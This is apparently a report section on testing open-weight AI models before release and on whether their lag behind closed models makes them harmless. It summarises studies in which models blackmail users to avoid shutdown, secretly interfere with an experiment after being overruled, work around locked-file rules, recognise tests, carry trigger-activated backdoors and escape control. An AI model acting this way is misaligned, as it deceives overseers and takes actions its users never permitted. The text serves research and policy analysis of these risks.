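The upgrade to Llama-3-405B probably made little difference. By February 2025 people could download DeepSeek R1, which reasoned well and was much cheaper to run. Usually a newer open model will offer the same ability before anyone improves an old one. That would change if governments banned new open releases, as they do in "Decentralised mayhem". People who wanted to run AI without a provider's permission would then have a strong reason to keep improving the models already online, because those would be the best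 available to them.

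## Can misalignment be found before release?

The worked example came out against latent misalignment largely because it assumed that tests catch 90% of misuse hazards and only 30% of misalignment. Some gap of that kind is plausible. Whether people can misuse a model depends mainly on what it can do, which testers can find out by making it try. Misalignment concerns what a model tends to do when nobody is testing it, which no test can observe directly. The size of the gap depends on how developers test and what they do with the results.

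### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

People can remove a model's refusals, so before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harm to see how dangerous it could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The team assumed an attacker who had expert skills, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

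The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist problems, including lab protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles where players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

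On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat human experts. Overall, though, the fine-tuned model was no more dangerous than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It never beat o3 at hacking, and neither model could get through any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

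Wallace and colleagues may have missed some of the danger. Their training data were fairly limited and their software simple, and they didn't put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also gave a lot of weight to the finding that gpt-oss added little to what existing open models could already do. As they point out, each model in a long series of releases could add little while the series as a whole reached a dangerous level.

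Clean test results also get harder to obtain as models improve. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Testing had failed to settle the question, but a developer that knows which risk it hasn't ruled out can keep the weights private without measuring that risk exactly.

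Testing models with malicious fine-tuning has since become standard advice. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case tests of this kind a crucial step before an open release. Tse and colleagues want the tests to cover other changes an attacker could make, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another.

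Governments have also begun to run their own tests of open models' abilities. Moonshot made its model Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Before it did, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2, had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objection. Moonshot still published the weights on 27 July.

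So the testers found a hazard while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights. Z.AI had no such chance with GLM-5.2, because it published the model on 16 June and CAISI (2026) didn't finish its assessment until 8 July. In the worked example, 90% was the share of hazards that testers find and developers then deal with. Testers may well find 90% of hazards, but developers seem unlikely to deal with nearly that many. Moonshot's decision might be defensible if a model so far behind the American ones adds little danger, but then the calculation should treat the hazard as less serious, not as caught.

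### Giving a model a reason to misbehave

People who test for misalignment have no attacker to imitate, so they have to guess which situations might lead a model to act against its developer or user, and then build those situations. In 2025 Anthropic did this with models from across the industry, including the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. Some blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and some took harmful actions in scenarios about corporate espionage and murder.

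Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, considered those scenarios contrived, partly because of the heavy time pressure on the models. They wrote 35 calmer scenarios set in industries such as finance and healthcare. In each, an AI agent doing routine office work reads emails that reveal a threat, such as a plan to replace it, and an opportunity to do something about it. They ran every scenario 25 times with each model, then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaved.

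| Model | Weights | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 33.1 | 18.4 | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 62.1 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 4.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 misbehaved in a third of the test runs that gave it both a motive and a means to do so. A tester who hadn't thought to include either would have seen almost no misbehavior.

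The table also shows that a closed model can be worse than an open one. Across 24 models, though, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found an average alignment score of 4.05 out of 5 for closed models and 3.41 for open ones, and the bottom nine were all open. The open model gpt-oss-120b still came seventh overall, so a developer can publish a fairly well-behaved model with enough effort.

Anthropic's researchers returned to the subject in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). In one scenario, an agent's boss was closing his start-up and wanted to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 17. This counts as misuse, because the agents were obeying a dishonest user. In another scenario, an agent had objected to an experiment at an AI company and the team had overruled it. Kimi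 K2.6 interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and DeepSeek V4 in 8, but they told the team what they had done in all but one of those runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and kept it secret in 11 of them.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They adjusted the scenarios, mostly using other models, until they found failures. A low rate for DeepSeek or Kimi might only mean that nobody had found the version of the scenario in which that model would fail.

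### Tests that start from real work

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) is the newest audit of open models, and it avoids invented scenarios as far as possible. Lim and Neo took 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent and cut each one off partway through. The model under test then took over as the agent, while a second AI played the user and made up the results of the agent's commands. A third AI compared these sessions with genuine ones and picked them as more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43% on the same comparison, and sessions an AI invented from scratch scored 29%.

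In one situation the agent needed to change a locked file. All three models that Lim and Neo tested usually got around the lock, in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, perhaps because they treated the lock as a mistake. Lim and Neo then added a written rule against changing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one of them it acknowledged the rule and concluded, "I need to work around it." Kimi K3 was also the most likely to start editing files when the user had only asked questions.

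This is a mild form of misalignment at most. Kimi K3 was trying to finish the user's task, and its average score for overstepping was only 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. But Moonshot itself had reported in July that the model could be excessively proactive, and the weights are online anyway. With misalignment too, testers can find a fault without the developer dealing with it.

### When the model knows it is a test

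Bengio and colleagues list another problem among the past year's main developments: models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can do this by showing them records of tests and of real conversations and asking which were which. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four open models scored between 78% and 81%. In every family of closed models, the newest did best.

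Li and colleagues measured what models can work out when asked. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined what Kimi K3 works out unprompted, by running it through Anthropic's 2025 scenarios. In all 100 reasoning records that Agarwal read, the model identified the situation as a test. It used the phrase "agentic misalignment" in 42 of them and named Anthropic in 53. Presumably its training data included descriptions of the scenarios.

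Yet the same model voiced a suspicion in only 2 of the 300 sessions that Lim and Neo extended from real work. Better tests can apparently avoid this problem, though a model might suspect a test without writing that down. Failing to notice a test doesn't make a model safer, either. MEXC reports that when the Singapore company Neo Research tested for awareness earlier in 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and DeepSeek V4 Pro only 17%, and that researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning.

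It is hard to know whether a model's awareness of being tested makes its results look better or worse. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it expects someone to be watching, or badly because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. In one of Agarwal's set-ups, Kimi K3 recognised the blackmail scenario as a test in about nine runs out of ten and still used blackmail in roughly a quarter. In the murder scenario, it recognised the test almost every time and never did anything harmful. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cautions that people easily misread results from staged conditions, and this applies to alarming results as much as to reassuring ones.

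More realistic tests don't settle the matter either. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a way to make automated audits more realistic by having an AI criticise and rewrite each step. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of audits judged more realistic than genuine use from 10% to 26%. But the more realistic audits also brought out less worrying behaviour. Some of the earlier bad behaviour may have been a reaction to an obviously fake situation, or the more realistic audits may have contained weaker temptations. The latter happened in Lim and Neo's tests, where agents sometimes never came across the colleague's login details that were meant to tempt them.

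Agarwal's audit also shows why the developer's own product is the wrong thing to test before an open release. On Moonshot's service, with a filter in place and the model reasoning before it answered, Kimi K3 resorted to blackmail in 4% of runs. Agarwal then ran the official weights on another company's service, without the filter and with reasoning switched off, and the rate rose to between 22% and 26%, depending on how he scored the answers. This is a small audit by one person, and because he changed both things at once, it isn't clear which mattered. But anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can make both changes, just as anyone with a model's weights could remove safeguards like those that made OpenAI's agents much less likely to break into other systems.

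### Hidden behaviour that training leaves in place

A developer that finds bad behaviour will normally try to train it away, but this can leave a hidden version behind. In 2024, researchers trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared in the prompt. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. In some cases, training against the misbehaviour taught the models to recognise the cue more precisely, so they looked safer in tests.

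The result shows that if a model had a hidden aim, a developer could run the usual safety training, see a clean test result and wrongly conclude that the model was safe. To catch the problem, testers would have to happen to use the cue that triggers the behaviour, and they can't try every prompt. The result doesn't show that ordinary training creates hidden aims, because the researchers had put the behaviour there themselves.

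Later work gives some grounds for optimism. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden aim and asked separate teams to discover it. Most did, although access to the weights and training data made a big difference. However, the teams knew there might be something to find, and the model was much less capable than current ones. Open models are harder to check because many people modify and repost them. Casper and colleagues warn that any one of these people can plant a hidden behaviour like this, and the original developer's tests would have missed it because it was not yet there.

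### Faults that don't exist yet

Someone can also introduce misalignment by accident (route 3). Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the usual example, a model that has learned to write code with security holes without warning the user may start giving hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

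How often this happens varies a lot between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 12 open models after fine-tuning on secure and insecure code. The insecure code reliably made DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B more misaligned. It did the same to three other models in one run but not clearly in another, and it had no consistent effect on the remaining seven, including both gpt-oss models. Some of what looks like misalignment may also be general damage from the fine-tuning, since all eight open models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) gave less coherent answers afterward.

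A developer can therefore check how prone a model is to this problem by fine-tuning it on a few bad datasets. But it can't test for the misalignment itself, which doesn't exist until somebody fine-tunes the model on data they choose. Malicious fine-tuning gets around this difficulty for misuse because the developer can imitate the most capable attacker it is worried about, and weaker attackers should achieve no more. This doesn't work for misalignment because anyone who sets out to train a model to behave badly will succeed, so the worst case is equally bad for every model. The developer needs to know how often ordinary fine-tuning causes misalignment by accident, which would require predicting what thousands of strangers will do with the weights.

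### More people looking

If developers' own tests miss most misalignment, that is also a reason to let other people test their models. Publishing the weights lets anyone test a model for as long as they like, including people the developer would never have invited. They can also study what happens inside the model as it runs, whereas outsiders usually see only a closed model's answers.

Studying the internals of open models has already produced useful results, some about test awareness. Li and colleagues describe research on Llama-3.3-70B in which simple statistical methods could detect from the model's internal activity whether it took a situation for a test. Another group found that this signal gets predictably stronger as models get larger, in four families of open models. Researchers have also changed how safely models behave by strengthening or weakening such signals. A tester can therefore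 suppress a model's recognition of a test and see whether it starts to misbehave, which is a much better check than assuming it hasn't noticed the test. Anthropic can do the same with its closed models, but outsiders can't.

Outsiders can also audit a model quickly. Agarwal published his audit of Kimi K3 two weeks after the release of its weights, and he could separate the model's behavior from the effects of Moonshot's filter only because another company was free to run the model. Most of what people know about emergent misalignment in particular models also comes from open models, because researchers can fine-tune them however they want.

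A developer could get part of this benefit before release by giving the weights to selected testers. UK AISI considers such full-access audits one of the two most important techniques for managing open models, along with filtering the training data. A few invited teams will try fewer things than the whole research community would, but they can report faults while the developer can still fix the model. A fault found then does much less harm than the same fault found a month after publication.

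Releasing a model's weights also removes one of the best ways of finding misalignment. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered many of their agents' unwanted actions by monitoring large amounts of real use inside their own companies. Lim and Neo point out that many open models have no such monitoring. A fault that appears once in a million conversations might show up quickly in a large company's records. If the model were open, a thousand unconnected users would each see the fault, and each might dismiss it as a glitch.

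### What use is finding a fault too late?

The research organisation FAR.AI warns in *Security Stress Test* that once people share a trick for getting past an open model's safeguards, others can keep using it indefinitely. Publicising such a fault helps the people who want to exploit it.

Publicising misalignment mostly helps users, including those who keep the model. Somebody who runs Kimi K3 and has read Lim and Neo's results could give it an account that can't unlock important files, instead of relying on a written rule. Other developers can check their own models for the same tendency before publishing them. Early discovery by outsiders could therefore prevent a fair amount of harm even though the released weights don't change.

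Finding a fault after release helps only if users hear about it and act on it, and if the fault appears gradually. Knowing that Kimi K3 sometimes ignores rules about locked files is useful because each violation does limited damage. If outsiders instead discovered that a widely used open model misbehaves only when given a particular cue, they would have to warn everyone holding the weights before anyone used the cue, and publishing it would tell malicious people what to type.

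## Does lagging behind the best closed models make released models harmless?

Released models usually trail the best closed ones by several months, so many AI safety researchers treat loss of control as mainly a problem inside the leading companies. In August 2024, a critic of this view questioned several researchers who study how to keep AI systems under control. Most were much less worried about released models than about models still inside a company.

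Their argument is that a dangerous tendency should show up first in the strongest model, which only its developer has. The developer can then warn everyone before any published model is capable enough to have the same problem. The stronger models might also help with defence. One researcher who designs safety techniques for AI developers has argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, keep their models aligned or under control, even if others don't. Those models could defend against attacks by misaligned ones and compete with them for resources.

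A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that the intelligence explosion will last a year or two, about as long as the lag it assumes for open models. When the leading companies' AIs pass the human level, open models would be only somewhat better than the best AIs of early 2025, and much too weak to restrain a superintelligence. A reader asked Kokotajlo what research supported his view that a year's lag at such a time "means irrelevance". He replied that it follows from the takeoff speed in *AI 2027*, meaning how quickly AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. He had no survey of opinions on takeoff speed and said he wouldn't trust one, because hardly anyone has thought seriously about the subject.

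### Would a warning stop anyone from publishing?

Critics doubt that a company would report a serious problem quickly. Early in 2025 they pointed out that even Anthropic, which had probably made the strongest promises, had committed to publishing summaries of its safety tests only for models it had released. A company also can't pass on a warning it hasn't recognised, as when OpenAI failed to see the importance of its agents' rule-breaking in May 2026.

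Researchers also disagree on what should count as a warning. When experiments in 2024 showed models deceiving their developers, some experts were alarmed, others weren't, and senior policymakers hardly reacted.

Hacking provides a real test of how much advance warning helps. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated software exploits from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

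Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from that comparison, but independent scores also put the two models close together. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 on an index of hacking ability and Mythos Preview at 165. So the warning gave defenders about four valuable months to prepare, but it didn't prevent the release. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicted that hacking would be the first AI ability to frighten governments, and that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek would come under pressure to hold back models that people could adapt for hacking, but any such pressure on Z.AI didn't stop it from releasing GLM-5.3.

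One willing publisher can make a dangerous model available to everyone, whatever other companies decide. In 2025 the critics named Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba as firmly committed to openness. Meta has since become less committed, and Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists its April 2026 model Muse Spark as available only through a programming interface. But Moonshot, Z.AI and others have kept publishing their models. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make the world more dependent on Chinese AI. If that is right, a warning from an American company is unlikely to stop Chinese releases.

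The quality of the remaining publishers' models still matters. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares models on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best published model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched a closed model from 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, matched a closed model from 177 days earlier. If all the Chinese developers stopped publishing, the public would be about six months behind instead of three.

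The closed model that Ergo matched was Claude Fable 5, which the US government had ordered Anthropic to restrict in June. Less than six months after that order, anyone could download a model with a similar overall score. (The government was worried about hacking in particular, and a general index doesn't show whether Ergo is equally good at that.)

### How far behind are published models?

A lag in months is the age of the closed model that a released one can match. It doesn't measure how much better the newest closed model is. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4's score from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June scored 60.

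Other evaluators reached different figures for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier, but only four months behind at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular hacking skill. It was almost seven months behind in a long simulated attack on a company's network, though the institute considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

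Evaluators also disagree about when a published model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best published model with earlier closed models to find the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated its index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the published model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the published model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag on the same models and tests was six months.

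The choice of test questions makes an even bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag across 17 benchmarks of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% to Opus 4.8's 60.7%. Both models scored above 97% on a set of contest mathematics problems, which left almost no room for a gap.

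Finally, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the 93-day figure was measured a month later. Likewise, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the lag as of October, two months after Z.AI released GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it measured | Date | Lag in months |
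| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, best published model | December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, best published model each day | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking ability of two published models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
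| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |

All these figures use closed models that outsiders could test. Raschka and Epoch AI point out that companies may have had stronger models in private. For loss of control inside a company, the relevant lead is that of its private models, which is probably longer than the table suggests.

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put it at less than a year and said it had shortened. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from 3 months to 4.

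### What is a six-month lead worth?

A six-month lag can be a small handicap or a hopeless one, depending on how fast the best closed models improve. One common measure of an AI's ability is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks it can complete. Suppose the best closed model can do tasks that take an expert 32 hours, and published models follow the same path six months later.

| Time in which ability doubles | Closed model's advantage | Longest task for the published model |
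| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 23 hours |
| 6 months | 2 times | 16 hours |
| 3 months | 4 times | 8 hours |
| 1 month | 64 times | 30 minutes |

At recent rates of progress, closed models' advantage is near the top of this table. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that published models are 4.4 months behind and that closed models' ability doubles every 5.5 months, which means closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as published models can. For hacking, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that ability was doubling every 4.7 months. With AISI's estimate that published models lag by four to seven months, this gives closed models an advantage of 1.8 to 2.8 times.

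The true advantage in hacking may be larger, because AISI later reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had greatly exceeded the trend. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index when Moonshot published it. Yet Shen (2026) reports, in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, that it scored 32.2% in the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. That gap is big, but Kokotajlo has a different kind in mind.

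His argument is about the bottom row. During an intelligence explosion the lag in months would probably grow too, because a leading company could speed up its research with private AIs that publishers would not have. Suppose the length of the tasks the leader's AIs can do starts doubling every month, while publishers' models, initially six months behind, still take six months to double. A year later the publishers are eleven months behind, and the leader's AIs can do tasks 2,048 times as long as the publishers' models can.

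The critics reply that a published model doesn't get weaker when somebody builds a better one. They argue that if people in *AI 2027* fear losing control of the best models of 2027, they should still fear equally capable published models a year later.

Whether lagging behind makes a released model harmless depends on what the model is trying to do. A rogue AI that has to outwit a stronger AI would probably fail if it is 64 times behind. One that only needs to rent servers and pay its bills may do as well as the leading model would have a year earlier, unless someone has made this harder in the meantime. The lead gives defenders time to prepare. In a faster takeoff, the leading AIs could do much more work during a six-month lead, but people would still have only six months to install updates, pass laws or build vaccine factories.

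Small models, which are the easiest to hide, will also improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the best AI models from a year or less before. By that measure, a rogue AI on an ordinary computer would be about a year behind the frontier. That would be a large gap during an intelligence explosion, but not at the pace of AI progress in 2026.

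### Can stronger AIs hold weaker ones in check?

Kokotajlo has answered the critics' question, though he stressed that he wasn't confident. He imagined a minor company publishing a model as capable as the one from February 2027 sometime in 2028, though he thought the obvious risks made this far from certain. By then, many superintelligences would be working throughout the economy and the military. They would have access to intelligence agencies' data and would probably discover any terrorists using the published model to build a biological weapon. In the race ending, he said, they would also attack any rivals that posed a real threat.

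Even if a group did release mirror life, Kokotajlo expected the superintelligences to know how to stop it, or at least how to keep people safe while it wrecked the biosphere. Keeping people safe through that would be very impressive, but a published model that helped wreck the biosphere would still have mattered. Kokotajlo also doubted that many groups want to build such weapons. He said he would be much more worried if somebody could show him ten groups that wanted to and lacked only the expertise.

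This defence works only if the leading AIs are in place before the published model becomes dangerous, and if their greater ability gives them an advantage. The second condition doesn't always hold. In hacking, a strong defender can find flaws before anyone else, but every fix it publishes gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the delay before a fix reaches users. The model studied fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, then built working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 of computing power each. Loading a web page could let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal passwords.

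GLM-5.3 didn't need to be better than the AI that found the flaws, because it could use the fixes to locate them. If defenders use stronger AIs to find more flaws but updates reach users no faster, weaker models will have more fixes to work from. A browser maker can deliver updates faster, and probably should, but hospitals and factories often run software that nobody updates for years.

A weaker model may also be cheap enough to try many times. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Repetition won't help if every attempt gets stuck in the same place, and V4 Pro got stuck earlier than Opus 4.6. But the OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face even though most of their actions failed.

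The leaders' advantage should be more useful against a rogue AI that has to earn money. Stronger AIs can do the same paid work better, and customers have little reason to hire an anonymous agent of doubtful origin. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. A rogue AI based on one of those models would probably find legitimate work difficult and might turn to fraud as a result.

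All of this depends on the defending AIs being aligned. If the leading AIs are misaligned, they may still suppress rogue copies of a released model to avoid competition. People would then be safe from the released model but would lose control to the AIs protecting them. That would confirm that the danger starts inside companies, but it would also mean that the leading AIs had not kept people safe. Misaligned AIs might also make deals with rogue ones, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

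The danger from released models therefore depends on the leading AIs' alignment as well as on the speed of takeoff:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AIs are aligned | They can contain most rogue copies, but perhaps not an attack that needs to succeed only once | Published models are close behind, so it matters a great deal whether attack is easier than defence |
| Leading AIs are misaligned | People probably lose control to the leading AIs first | Either the leading AIs or a published model could escape control first |

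Kokotajlo's reply best fits the top left of the table, where released models matter least. *AI 2027* has a fast takeoff in both endings, but only the slowdown ending has aligned AIs to police released models. In the race ending, released models are unimportant because something worse has already happened.

### What if the leading companies slow down?

A deliberate slowdown could move the world from the left of that table to the right. Suppose closed models stop improving while published ones, six months behind, continue to double in ability every six months. The published models catch up after six months, and after a year they are twice as capable as the closed models that are supposed to defend against them.

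As the critics warn, a slowdown could therefore reduce the danger inside companies but increase the danger outside, especially from harms that require less ability than taking over the world. A slowdown also makes it harder to use stronger AIs to police the published ones, because the leading AIs lose their lead while researchers work on making them safe.

The calculation probably overestimates how quickly publishers would catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities its developers extracted from American models. The committee has a reason to emphasise this practice, because it wants tougher action against it. To the extent that the finding is right, Chinese developers would have less to copy once the American companies paused, and would improve more slowly as they approached the frontier. Publishers might also join the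 pause, although a single capable publisher could break it.

Defenders would also gain something from a pause. Companies could keep using their existing models to look for flaws, and the rest of the world would have more time to install the fixes. A six-month pause might help defenders more than six months of faster AI progress if their main weakness is slow updates, but it might help them less if their main weakness is that nobody has yet built an AI that can stop an attack.

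So far the leading companies haven't slowed down. In October 2026 the two best closed models scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index. By 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

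## Why do some hold that openness matters more for misuse?

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, used to think open AI was dangerous mainly because people might be unable to control it. In 2015 he treated the idea of a villain using it almost as a joke. By August 2026 he had decided that published weights add little to the threat of an AI takeover and that human misuse is the bigger worry. He had since learned that building powerful AI takes enormous computing power, which people don't get by downloading a model.

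### The most careless developer

Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, just after Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI. The founders planned to share their work so that no single company would own the most powerful AI. An interviewer asked them whether sharing it would also help "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good, and that their many AIs would restrain the occasional bad actor.

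Alexander thought they should worry less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first and doesn't test what he builds. If Dr. Evil could control a superintelligence, somebody would have solved the hardest part of the problem, and Alexander would "declare victory". Dr. Amoral's rival, Dr. Good, would spend years making sure an AI was safe before switching it on. But if Dr. Good publishes his findings as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the tests, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

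Alexander accepted that openness would work as OpenAI hoped if AI improved slowly and was easy to control, but he wasn't willing to rely on either condition. He suggested that once researchers had an AI as smart as a cow, they might reach human intelligence by setting one number in the code, and superintelligence by adding a zero to that number.

### Bostrom's control problem and political problem

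Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work had shaped Alexander's essay, examined the question more systematically in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He distinguishes the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to get the people who command such an AI to use it for the common good. He uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

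Openness makes the control problem harder by shrinking the lead that developers have over their competitors. Suppose an AI needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a few weeks' lead would have to let a less careful competitor overtake it. The same applies if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. However, outsiders who can see the work may notice dangers that the developers have convinced themselves don't exist.

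The effects on the political problem are also mixed. Openness helps protect people from misuse by the powerful, because it makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. But it also leaves more people able to act independently, and if biotechnology ever makes a devastating organism easy to create and hard to stop, one of them will probably release it. Bostrom tentatively concluded that the political effects of openness, too, would increase the risk of an existential catastrophe.

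Publishing weights is different from the openness Bostrom had in mind. A competitor who downloads a finished model usually doesn't get the code or data behind it and still has to find the hardware to build a better one, so publishing weights tightens the race between developers less than sharing every research result would. But Bostrom also warned that AIs built from the same template might share a flaw, so people couldn't rely on them to keep one another in check. That warning applies even more strongly to published weights, because copies of a single model all start with the same flaws.

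Bostrom also noticed that irreversibility has a use. A developer could publish its work now and stop when AI became dangerous, but a policy it can drop so easily isn't a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Releasing weights makes the promise credible because nobody can withdraw them, but only for the model released. Meta, for example, published Llama 2 but kept Muse Spark closed.

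### From algorithms to finished models

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, responds to an open letter in which Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies supported open weights. Alexander describes himself as neutral. He values open weights because they let people own their AI instead of borrowing it on a company's terms, but he doubts that societies will tolerate them for long.

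He calls the takeover threat from open weights "limited". If closed models are aligned, he argues, they would have a lead of about six months to help people prepare. If they aren't, the big companies don't have things under control anyway. He finds human misuse "more troubling" because AIs can already hack effectively and may soon help with biological weapons.

In a footnote, he explains that he objected to OpenAI's original plan because he and others assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone who got hold of them could have become a frontier laboratory. They didn't yet know about computing power, training and scaling. Today, he writes, people with an open model "can use it but not improve upon it".

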